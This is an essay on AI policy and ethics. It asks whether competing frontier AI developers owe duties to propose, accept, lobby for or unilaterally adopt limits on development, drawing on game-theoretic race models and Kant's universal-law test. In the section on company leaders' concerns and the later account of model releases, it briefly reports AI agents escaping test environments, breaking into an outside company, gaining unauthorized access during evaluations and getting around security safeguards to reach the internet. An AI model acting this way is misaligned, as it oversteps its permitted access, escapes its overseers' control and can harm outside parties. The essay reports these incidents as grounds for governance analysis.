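# Duties to Seek Mutual Restraint Among Competing AI Developers

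## What it means to have a duty to seek mutual restraint

A duty to seek mutual restraint is an obligation to work for limits on both oneself and one's competitors. In artificial intelligence, the idea applies to a handful of companies that keep advancing the technology even though their leaders say it is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. These companies usually say that if one of them stopped alone, it would lose its place to rivals without reducing the danger. Even if that is right, the company may still have a duty to try to get everyone to slow down together, by proposing terms, agreeing to fair terms from others and asking governments to turn them into law.

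The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the United States, the main ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping work that would make AI models more capable. For example, a company could postpone a large training run or pause further development until outside testers have finished. Business Standard listed both measures in explaining what a slowdown could involve. Keeping a finished model from the public does not by itself count as restraint, because the company may still use that model internally to build the next one without slowing its work.

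Pacing, the milder course that most of the company leaders now talk about, means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Safety work includes security, testing and alignment, which is the effort to make a model's behavior match what people intend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the word in this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In his account, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

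A binding rule is a limit that someone other than the developer can enforce. A statute enforced by a regulator is binding, but a company's own safety policy is not, however strict, because the company can rewrite it. For example, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal for a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

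### Four separate duties

People arguing about competing AI developers tend to conflate four obligations. A company can have one of these obligations without the others, and evidence that it has met one may have no bearing on whether it has met another.

The duty to propose limits requires a company to say what everyone, itself included, should do. Saying only that somebody should slow the industry down hardly counts, because rivals and officials need terms they can answer, amend or refuse.

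The duty to accept limits applies when someone else, such as a rival or a government, has offered fair terms, even if the company would have preferred its own. It can apply even to a company that has never proposed limits itself and thinks the alarm is exaggerated.

The duty to lobby for law is a duty to try to persuade legislators and regulators. A company carries it out through testimony, drafting, money, and its executives' time, as it would for any other bill. Presumably the duty also rules out working quietly against the same measures. A company that signed a private pact with its competitors and then opposed a statute with identical content would have accepted limits but failed to lobby for making them law.

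The duty to stop alone would require a company to slow down or halt regardless of what its rivals do. How much the company would lose depends on its position relative to them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes "burning a lead," in which a company uses its head start for safety and does not fall behind, from "dropping out of the race," in which it slows down knowing that others will pass it. He classes both as individual restraint, as opposed to collective restraint, in which several parties slow down because of some dealing between them or because an outside body, such as a regulator, makes them.

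A company can propose shared limits, accept them and lobby for them while it continues to compete. Doing so does not commit it to any particular speed before its rivals are under the same limits. Only the duty to stop unilaterally forbids it to continue. Amodei's position combines support for shared limits with continued development. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legislation and described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, a condition that depends on the technology and not on what rivals agree to.

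In a University of Edinburgh blog post on climate change, the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps asked a similar question about what one person ought to do when people should be acting together but are not. She considered three duties the person could be under. A mimicking duty is to do what a fair and effective collective scheme would have required of them, such as cutting their own emissions. A promotional duty is to try to bring the collective action about. The third is a duty to aid the victims or reduce the harm directly. An AI company that slows down alone by the amount a fair agreement would have demanded is mimicking, while proposing an agreement and lobbying for one are ways of promoting. Giving away safety research comes closest to direct help. Cripps's scheme has no separate place for accepting an offer, probably because a single polluter seldom receives one, but one of five AI companies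 might well receive one.

### A few companies, months apart

These distinctions matter in practice because the developers are so closely matched. In the November announcement that ABC News covered, Amodei put the usual gap between American AI companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. The six-week delay he announced for Anthropic's next model is therefore a substantial concession.

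ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that nothing physically prevents AI developers from slowing down, then listed the obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had put its sale off for the year. Anthropic went ahead on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

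Meanwhile, the people in charge say the pace is dangerous. Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable ones with less and less human involvement. He believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could attack computer systems. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He did not treat the episode as OpenAI's problem alone, and Anthropic had found three cases in which its own models gained unauthorized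 access to outside systems during evaluations.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, held much the same view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his belief that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### How the question became public in 2026

On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's understanding or control, and that society might need to buy time. But they said that every company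 and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools for slowing everyone at once did not exist. They therefore asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they did not promise to slow down themselves. Under the four duties, the letter counts as lobbying for the mechanisms that would make mutual limits possible.

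SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures at launch, and the total soon passed 1,200. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a rough tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. He found xAI conspicuously missing.

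An employee's signature does not commit an employer, but two employers added their own support. Anthropic backed the letter outright. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

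The signers also disagreed among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather plan ahead than react in a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervened.

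Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. It contains a three-step plan, though he said the steps need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, independent assessors with lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help to assess the alignment of models, including the processes that train them. Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
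2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult, Amodei wrote, and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible and with due attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance. ABC News described a range of possible agreements, from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, up to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei considered much harder to get.

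The plan relates to several of the duties. Anthropic acted alone on evaluators, but it made a proposal and asked for government help on the pace of development rather than slowing down alone.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rival leaders responded within hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and the details needed working through. He connected the essay with his own July proposal for an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Berkowitz's account of the responses includes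 no Meta executive.

These endorsements differ in content. Altman accepted one specific term, while Hassabis accepted a general direction. Musk soon qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from public use. Withholding them would be caution about release, which need not involve restraint in the sense defined above.

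The duty to stop alone came up the same day, when David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their proposal for mutual limits was a bid for regulatory capture (rules bent to suit the companies they govern) or an election-season maneuver. Sacks treated willingness to slow down alone as proof that such a proposal is sincere.

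Releases continued through all this. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, five weeks after its chief scientist signed the July letter and nine days before Altman endorsed Amodei's essay. It did delay training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps elsewhere. But in November the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

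### Questions for a judge of a company's conduct

Anyone who has to decide whether a developer has done its duty in these circumstances needs answers to the following questions.

1. What kind of race is it? Would each developer press on whatever the others did, or would it hold back if it could be sure that they would?
2. A developer may reason that it had better build the technology before someone worse does. What happens if every developer reasons that way?
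3. Must a developer be ready to join whoever is willing to cooperate, even when some rivals never will be?
4. Does it owe help in creating institutions that could set limits, although it has promised nobody anything?
5. Which developer should speak first?
6. How should a company word a promise to hold back if others do, so that rivals can rely on it?
7. Should the limits come from a private agreement, with the risk of breaking antitrust law (the law against agreements between competitors that restrict competition), or from public rules?
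8. When should a company hold back alone for a time, and what should it conclude from the way its rivals respond?
9. How can competitors check that the others are keeping their word?
10. What happened when earlier firms and scientists asked for rules on their own field?
11. Is a company that calls for rules while it races a hypocrite, and what evidence would show it?
12. What does a developer still owe if agreement looks out of reach?

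## Working out what kind of race the developers are in

What a developer owes its rivals and the public depends partly on why the others are racing. If they would hold back once they trusted one another, a company can do much of its duty by trusting its rivals and earning their trust. If they would keep racing even after their rivals stopped, a company that trusts them will lose the race, and its duty is mainly to press for rules with penalties. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to tell these cases apart.

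### Two games that are easy to confuse

Suppose two developers each choose either to hold back or to race. A developer's score for each outcome measures how much it wants that outcome, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. The scores below are invented. In each cell, the developer's own score comes first and its rival's second.

In an assurance game, each party prefers to hold back if the others do, and to race if they do not.

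| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The economist Amartya Sen gave the game its name in the 1960s. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that the philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote a book about. Hunters must work together to bring down a stag, but any of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure the others will cooperate has no reason to chase hares, so the hunt fails only if the hunters doubt one another.

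In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back than if all raced. Raising only the payoff for racing alone, from 3 to 5, creates this dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In both tables, mutual restraint scores 4 and mutual racing scores 2, and holding back alone is the worst outcome. The familiar complaint that no company can safely stop alone therefore fits either game. A lab that slows alone risks defeat in an assurance game too, though Axios cited that risk in calling the laboratories' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma." Telling the two games apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were certain that every rival had stopped.

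### How much trust is enough

Let p be the probability the developer assigns to its rival holding back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore the better choice once p exceeds 2/3. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3p + 2 on average, which is more than 4p for every possible p, so the developer does better by racing however much it trusts its rival.

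Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the general condition for when a company should cooperate, which is that pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Here *p* is the probability that the other company cooperates, and the payoffs are *a* for mutual cooperation, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting against a cooperator and *d* for mutual defection. They used "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safe and socially beneficial development while competing as hard as before on everything else. The inequality also applies to slowing down, though that is a bigger sacrifice.

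They drew five factors from this condition. The last column of the table applies each one to the assurance game above, where the threshold starts at 2/3.

| Factor | What it means | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is more confident that others will cooperate | p rises toward the threshold, which stays at 2/3 |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Raising 4 to 5 cuts the threshold to 1/2 |
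| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Raising 0 to 1 cuts it to 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperator gains less | Lowering 3 to 2 cuts it to 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worth less | Lowering 2 to 1 cuts it to 1/2 |

Low exposure is the factor that a government or a group of companies might influence most directly, by protecting whoever holds back first. Exposure may also already be lower than developers assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from American models and proven methods. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American laboratories slowed down, the Chinese ones would lose some of that help. This is a reason to score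 American restraint above 0, at least against China. The reason is much weaker for a single American company whose domestic rivals are close behind and do their own frontier research.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same protection still leaves racing as the better choice. Raising the value of holding back alone to 1 makes holding back worth 3p + 1, but racing is still worth 3p + 2, which is higher for any value of p. The gain from racing alone has to fall for holding back to become the better choice.

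The number of rivals also matters. Suppose a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and one of them racing is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Each rival must then be about 90 percent likely to hold back for the chance that all four do so to reach 2/3, or about 84 percent likely under the protected threshold of 1/2. In reality the decisions are linked, since the companies watch each other. One defection could set off the rest, but an arrangement that covered all four could also raise confidence in all of them.

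Askell and colleagues thought that one-round examples like these make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. They also warned that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has already sped up progress drastically, that warning deserves more weight now than it did in 2019.

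### A race in which everyone cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition erodes safety even when nobody wants a disaster.

1. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
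3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the added risk balance when se/μ equals 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if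 that formula gives 1 or more. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with μ, because a larger μ makes skill matter more than cutting corners.

The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when μ is 2. At that value, two teams can differ in capability by up to 2 points, while a team that drops every precaution gains only 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
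|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities generally increases the danger. When capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close the second is and drops precautions to stay in front if the gap is small. Companies that are a few months apart and publish test scores against one another look uncomfortably like this case. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

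If every team began with full precautions and no knowledge of capabilities, one team could gain by trimming its precautions whenever e × n is greater than μ. The teams are then in a prisoner's dilemma. When e × n is less than μ, they give up nothing they care about by taking full precautions. There is no range in between where the outcome depends on whether the teams trust each other, partly because they choose only once and cannot respond to each other.

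### What newer models change

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster they would face by racing.

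- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In the middle range, the firms are playing an assurance game. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race if its rival does, even though both firms would do better if both slowed down.

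Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so they are in what game theorists call Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so the rest of the world may badly want restraint that neither firm wants. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account.

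*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how the same race can look different in a single round and as a whole. In a single round, the game is Deadlock, because two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk. Once that risk passes about 13 percent, both unsafe players would have done better if both had been safe, although unsafe play still earns more in every round. A company that judges itself quarter by quarter could easily mistake this dilemma for Deadlock.

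Secrecy can also change which game the developers are in. When Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, a firm could speed up unseen and gain a lead before its rival reacted. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, two firms that both prefer pacing will race anyway, because poor information has created what amounts to a prisoner's dilemma. Outside evaluators who report on internal progress would shorten the delay.

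The two models concern different situations, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that knowledge is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn about each other before making a single choice, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can keep responding to what they see, so a firm that speeds up must expect its rival to speed up too.

Better information does not always help, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival might be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With middling trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and with high trust two rational firms almost never race forever. But a firm that can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped also loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. At middling trust,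 a modest gain in transparency can therefore eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, and only a larger gain restores it. Askell and colleagues had treated openness about intentions and actions more simply, as a means of building trust.

Developers may also differ in what they want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. It finds four possible situations. In the first, both states pause out of self-interest. In the second, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. The third is an assurance game. In the fourth, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races, seeing a chance to overtake. The preprint is about governments, so extending it to companies takes some caution.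 Still, one laggard among five developers could face a prisoner's dilemma while the other four face an assurance game.

### What the companies say they want

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei said he would prefer that, and that it would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

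These answers suggest an assurance game. Hassabis's is the better evidence because he was asked about the case that matters, in which he could count on his rivals. Amodei's preference for a world where everyone pauses is also compatible with a prisoner's dilemma. So is Altman's remark to reporters, quoted by Axios, that pacing is "in everyone's interest," since both players in a prisoner's dilemma could truthfully say that.

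By November, Amodei was stressing enforcement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his second essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." This is consistent with his position in January, since a company can be willing to hold back if the others do and still expect one of them to cheat. There is less public evidence about Musk. He predicted that companies would not slow their research, but this leaves open whether xAI would join a slowdown that it could trust.

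Statements of this kind are weak evidence in any case, because a company gains from its rivals' restraint in both games. A developer that would score 5 by racing alone has good reason to claim that it would score only 3. If its rivals believe it and hold back, it can race alone and score 5.

A company might also exaggerate in the other direction, calling the race a prisoner's dilemma to excuse itself from offering anything until there is a law. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view as central for those who favor racing and disputes it, arguing that racing raises the risks for everyone and makes opponents more likely to race. A company that says its rivals will never stop may make them less likely to stop.

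David Sacks raised a different motive when he objected to Amodei's plan. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the proposed rules while makers of small custom models cannot. If he is right, a large developer likes shared limits partly because they burden smaller competitors. That would be a good reason to examine closely how the rules are drafted, but it would not show that the company would break them, since a company that profits from a rule has less reason to cheat on it.

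A developer's sacrifices are better evidence of its preferences than its interviews are. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a more specific sacrifice, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The delay suggests that Anthropic does not always regard racing as its best choice, but it cannot show what the company would do if all its rivals stopped.

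### What each game asks of a conscientious developer

In an assurance game, a developer that thinks the race is too fast but is still running in it needs to make restraint believable. It should say which limits it would keep, let outsiders check whether it keeps them, and word its promise so that it interlocks with the other developers' promises. It should also avoid exaggerating how aggressive its rivals are, because fear sustains this race. Each company needs to know that the others are willing to hold back, and that the others know it is willing too. John Schulman gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary.

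In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that makes a believable promise to hold back only shows its rivals when they can safely race, so a developer has to seek enforcement. Suppose a regulator could penalize racing, with the penalty measured in the same points as the table. If the penalty is greater than 2, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game. At 1.5, for example, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Even a fairly weak law could therefore make voluntary promises useful.

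In Deadlock, restraint depends more on a company's conscience, because the company has no self-interested reason to want limits. Any duty it has must come from the harm it would do to others, and a company that acted on that duty would be willing to accept a law that left it worse off.

A developer may face different games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. On that view, a company could reasonably admit evaluators because its rivals promised to do the same, but still insist on a law before accepting a limit on how fast it develops AI.

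Askell and colleagues point out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. But a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma, as the example of one-point protection showed. A developer that cannot tell which game it is in should therefore lobby for enforcement. It should also offer assurance in the meantime, because legislation takes time and the developer loses little if nobody accepts a conditional offer.

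### How a wrong diagnosis shows itself

When companies break an agreement, the order of events is the best clue to which game they are in. In an assurance game, a company speeds up after it learns, or wrongly suspects, that a rival has done so. Better information should persuade it to comply again. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company speeds up after learning that its rivals are keeping to the agreement, since that is when it gains most from racing. If violations increase as companies become more confident that the others are complying, then whoever relied on trust misjudged the game, and more meetings and pledges will not repair the agreement.

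Companies can also make the opposite mistake of wrongly believing they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they wait for a law and race in the meantime. This mistake is harder to see because it consists of steps toward restraint that nobody took. It becomes apparent if someone makes a credible offer and the others accept it promptly, or if the companies keep to limits that do not yet carry a penalty.

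Deadlock shows up as resistance to limits that are both mutual and enforceable. A company that says it races only because it fears being left behind should welcome a rule that binds every rival and carries real penalties. If it opposes such a rule, it may have a fair objection to the terms, but it should be able to say which terms it would accept. If it would accept none, fear of its rivals was not its main reason for racing.

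## Testing "better us than them" by asking what happens if every developer reasons that way

A developer that considers the race dangerous may stay in it partly from fear of being left behind and partly because it believes that it is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer with careful people in front. Philosophers call a principle that states what someone will do and for what purpose a maxim. This developer's maxim is "We will build frontier AI as fast as our rivals do, so that careful people hold the lead."

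Anthropic's account of its founding comes close to this maxim. In his second essay, Amodei says that a company that built AI carefully and influenced the rest of the industry could leave the world with less risk than if the company did not exist. He denies that this is a race to build safe AI first. But he makes the argument directly about countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

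Almost any developer can sincerely say "better us than them." One way to test this reason is to universalize it, which means asking what would follow if everyone in a similar position acted on it. The result does not depend on how many developers actually reason this way.

### What happens to the purpose

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as laws for everyone. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard compared three readings of what goes wrong when a maxim fails this test. On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable if everyone does it. On the teleological reading, universal adoption conflicts with some natural purpose or with the harmony of people's purposes. On the practical reading, which she defends, the action no longer achieves the person's purpose if everyone does it.

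Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never can. If everyone short of money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises and the man would get no loan. His lie works only because other borrowers are honest. Korsgaard concludes that the test forbids exactly those actions that work only if most people don't do the same.

Racing passes the test on the logical reading, since a world in which every developer races is easy to imagine, but it fails on the practical reading. If every company that thinks itself the most careful matches its rivals' speed, the company that really is the most careful gets no closer to the front. Whichever company was ahead stays ahead, and all of them reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

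Even if the most careful company happens to be in front, it cannot burn much of its lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, on testing and alignment without soon losing its place, because every rival is moving as fast as it can. The maxim would therefore work for one careful company only if the others did not follow it.

Korsgaard gives an example with the same structure, in which a man who is second in line for a job considers killing the favorite. If he only wanted someone dead, there would be no contradiction in everyone acting as he does, because killing works however many people do it. But he wants the job, and if murder were the usual way of getting jobs, the next person who wanted his would kill him. Korsgaard argues that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. Similarly, if every company races, the one that wins the lead is not secure enough in it to slow down.

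On Korsgaard's reading of Kant's test, the company's plan fails because it would defeat the company's own purpose if every developer followed it. The company cannot reply that it accepts the risks of a race, because it said it was racing to reduce them. John Stuart Mill thought the test came down to an appeal to bad results, in this case those of a universal race, but Korsgaard resists that reading.

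### Choosing one speed for everyone

The economist John Roemer turned a similar idea into mathematics. The publisher's description of his book *How We Cooperate* (Roemer, 2019) defines Kantian optimization as taking the actions one would like others to take. Roemer (2018) contrasts it with the usual reasoning in game theory, in which a Nash player takes the others' choices as given and looks for the best reply. A Kantian player instead looks for the single strategy they would most like everyone to play.

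In this example with invented numbers, two labs each choose a speed from 0 to 1. Each lab gains 4 times its own speed in profit and prestige, and loses 3 times the sum of both speeds to danger. A lab at speed x with a rival at speed y therefore gets 4x − 3(x + y) = x − 3y. The table gives the payoffs at speeds 0 and 1, with the lab's own payoff first.

| | Rival at speed 0 | Rival at speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
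| **Lab at speed 0** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **Lab at speed 1** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A lab reasoning alone sees that each unit of its own speed adds 1 to its payoff, whatever its rival does. It picks a speed of 1, the rival does the same, and each gets a payoff of −2. A lab that asks what speed it would want both labs to choose sets its own speed, x, equal to its rival's, y. Its payoff becomes 4x − 6x, or −2x, so it picks a speed of 0 and gets a payoff of 0.

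The Kantian lab compares two outcomes for itself, one in which both labs race and one in which neither does. It does not have to care about its rival to do this. Roemer (2017) stresses this difference between cooperation and altruism in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*.

He also proves that if the labs are alike and each always loses when its rival speeds up, no other combination of speeds could make one lab better off without making the other worse off. Suppose there were such a combination. If its two speeds differed, slowing the faster lab to match the slower would make the slower lab even better off. So whether the speeds differed or not, some common speed would be better than the one the labs had chosen as the best common speed, which is impossible.

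The best speed for all labs to share is not always zero. If each lab's gain from its own speed x were 8x − 4x², with diminishing returns, labs reasoning alone would each pick a speed of 5/8 and end up with about −0.31. The best common speed would be 1/4, which is closer to pacing than to halting and would give each lab 0.25. If the original gain were 7 times a lab's speed instead of 4, each lab would prefer both racing to both stopping, as in Deadlock.

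Roemer thinks the method suits only people who are in the same position and have grounds to trust one another. He accepts that the Nash answer is the rational one in a game that is played only once, with no history behind it. He also expects many people to be conditional Kantians, who cooperate once a large enough share of the others do. His example is recycling. Many people recycle even when nobody is watching, but some do so only if they believe that enough of their neighbors do too.

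How many developers hold back could depend heavily on how many rivals each needs to see do so first. Suppose that, of five developers, one will hold back regardless, a second will if one rival has, a third if two have, a fourth if three have, and the fifth never will. The first developer's restraint then brings in the next three. If the second developer instead needed two rivals to hold back, only the first would do so. Roemer notes that a strike can unravel in much the same way when a few workers cross the picket line, and that penalties may be needed only for those few. A law on AI might likewise matter mainly for the fifth developer.

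### Whose carefulness, and for what purpose

A company can try to pass the universal law test by describing its maxim more narrowly. "A company founded in San Francisco in 2021 by people who left OpenAI will race" fits Anthropic and hardly anyone else, so nothing would change if everyone adopted it. Korsgaard answers that the test is about whether a reason is good enough, so the maxim has to state the reason. A company's address and founding date are not reasons for racing.

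Being more careful than rivals is a reason to race, though, and it is harder to answer. If only the company that is actually the most careful raced, racing would still serve its purpose. But each company can act only on its own judgment of who that is. The maxim they can all follow is "race if we believe we are the most careful," and under that maxim they would all race.

A company could fix this by adopting the maxim "race if independent assessors find us the most careful, and hold back if they do not." That maxim passes the test, but it commits the company to giving the assessors access and holding back if they rank another developer as more careful. A company that claims the exception without accepting those terms is still judging its own case.

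A developer can also rewrite its purpose to pass the test. "We race so that at least one frontier developer is careful" still works if every developer adopts it, because if all of them were careful, at least one would be. "We race to make money" may also work, at least until a disaster wipes out the profits. Korsgaard admits that a great deal depends on how the purpose is described. Anyone judging a company should therefore use the purpose it has given to the public, its staff and its investors. If it told them that it races to make AI safe, it should not switch to a more modest purpose when that one fails the test.

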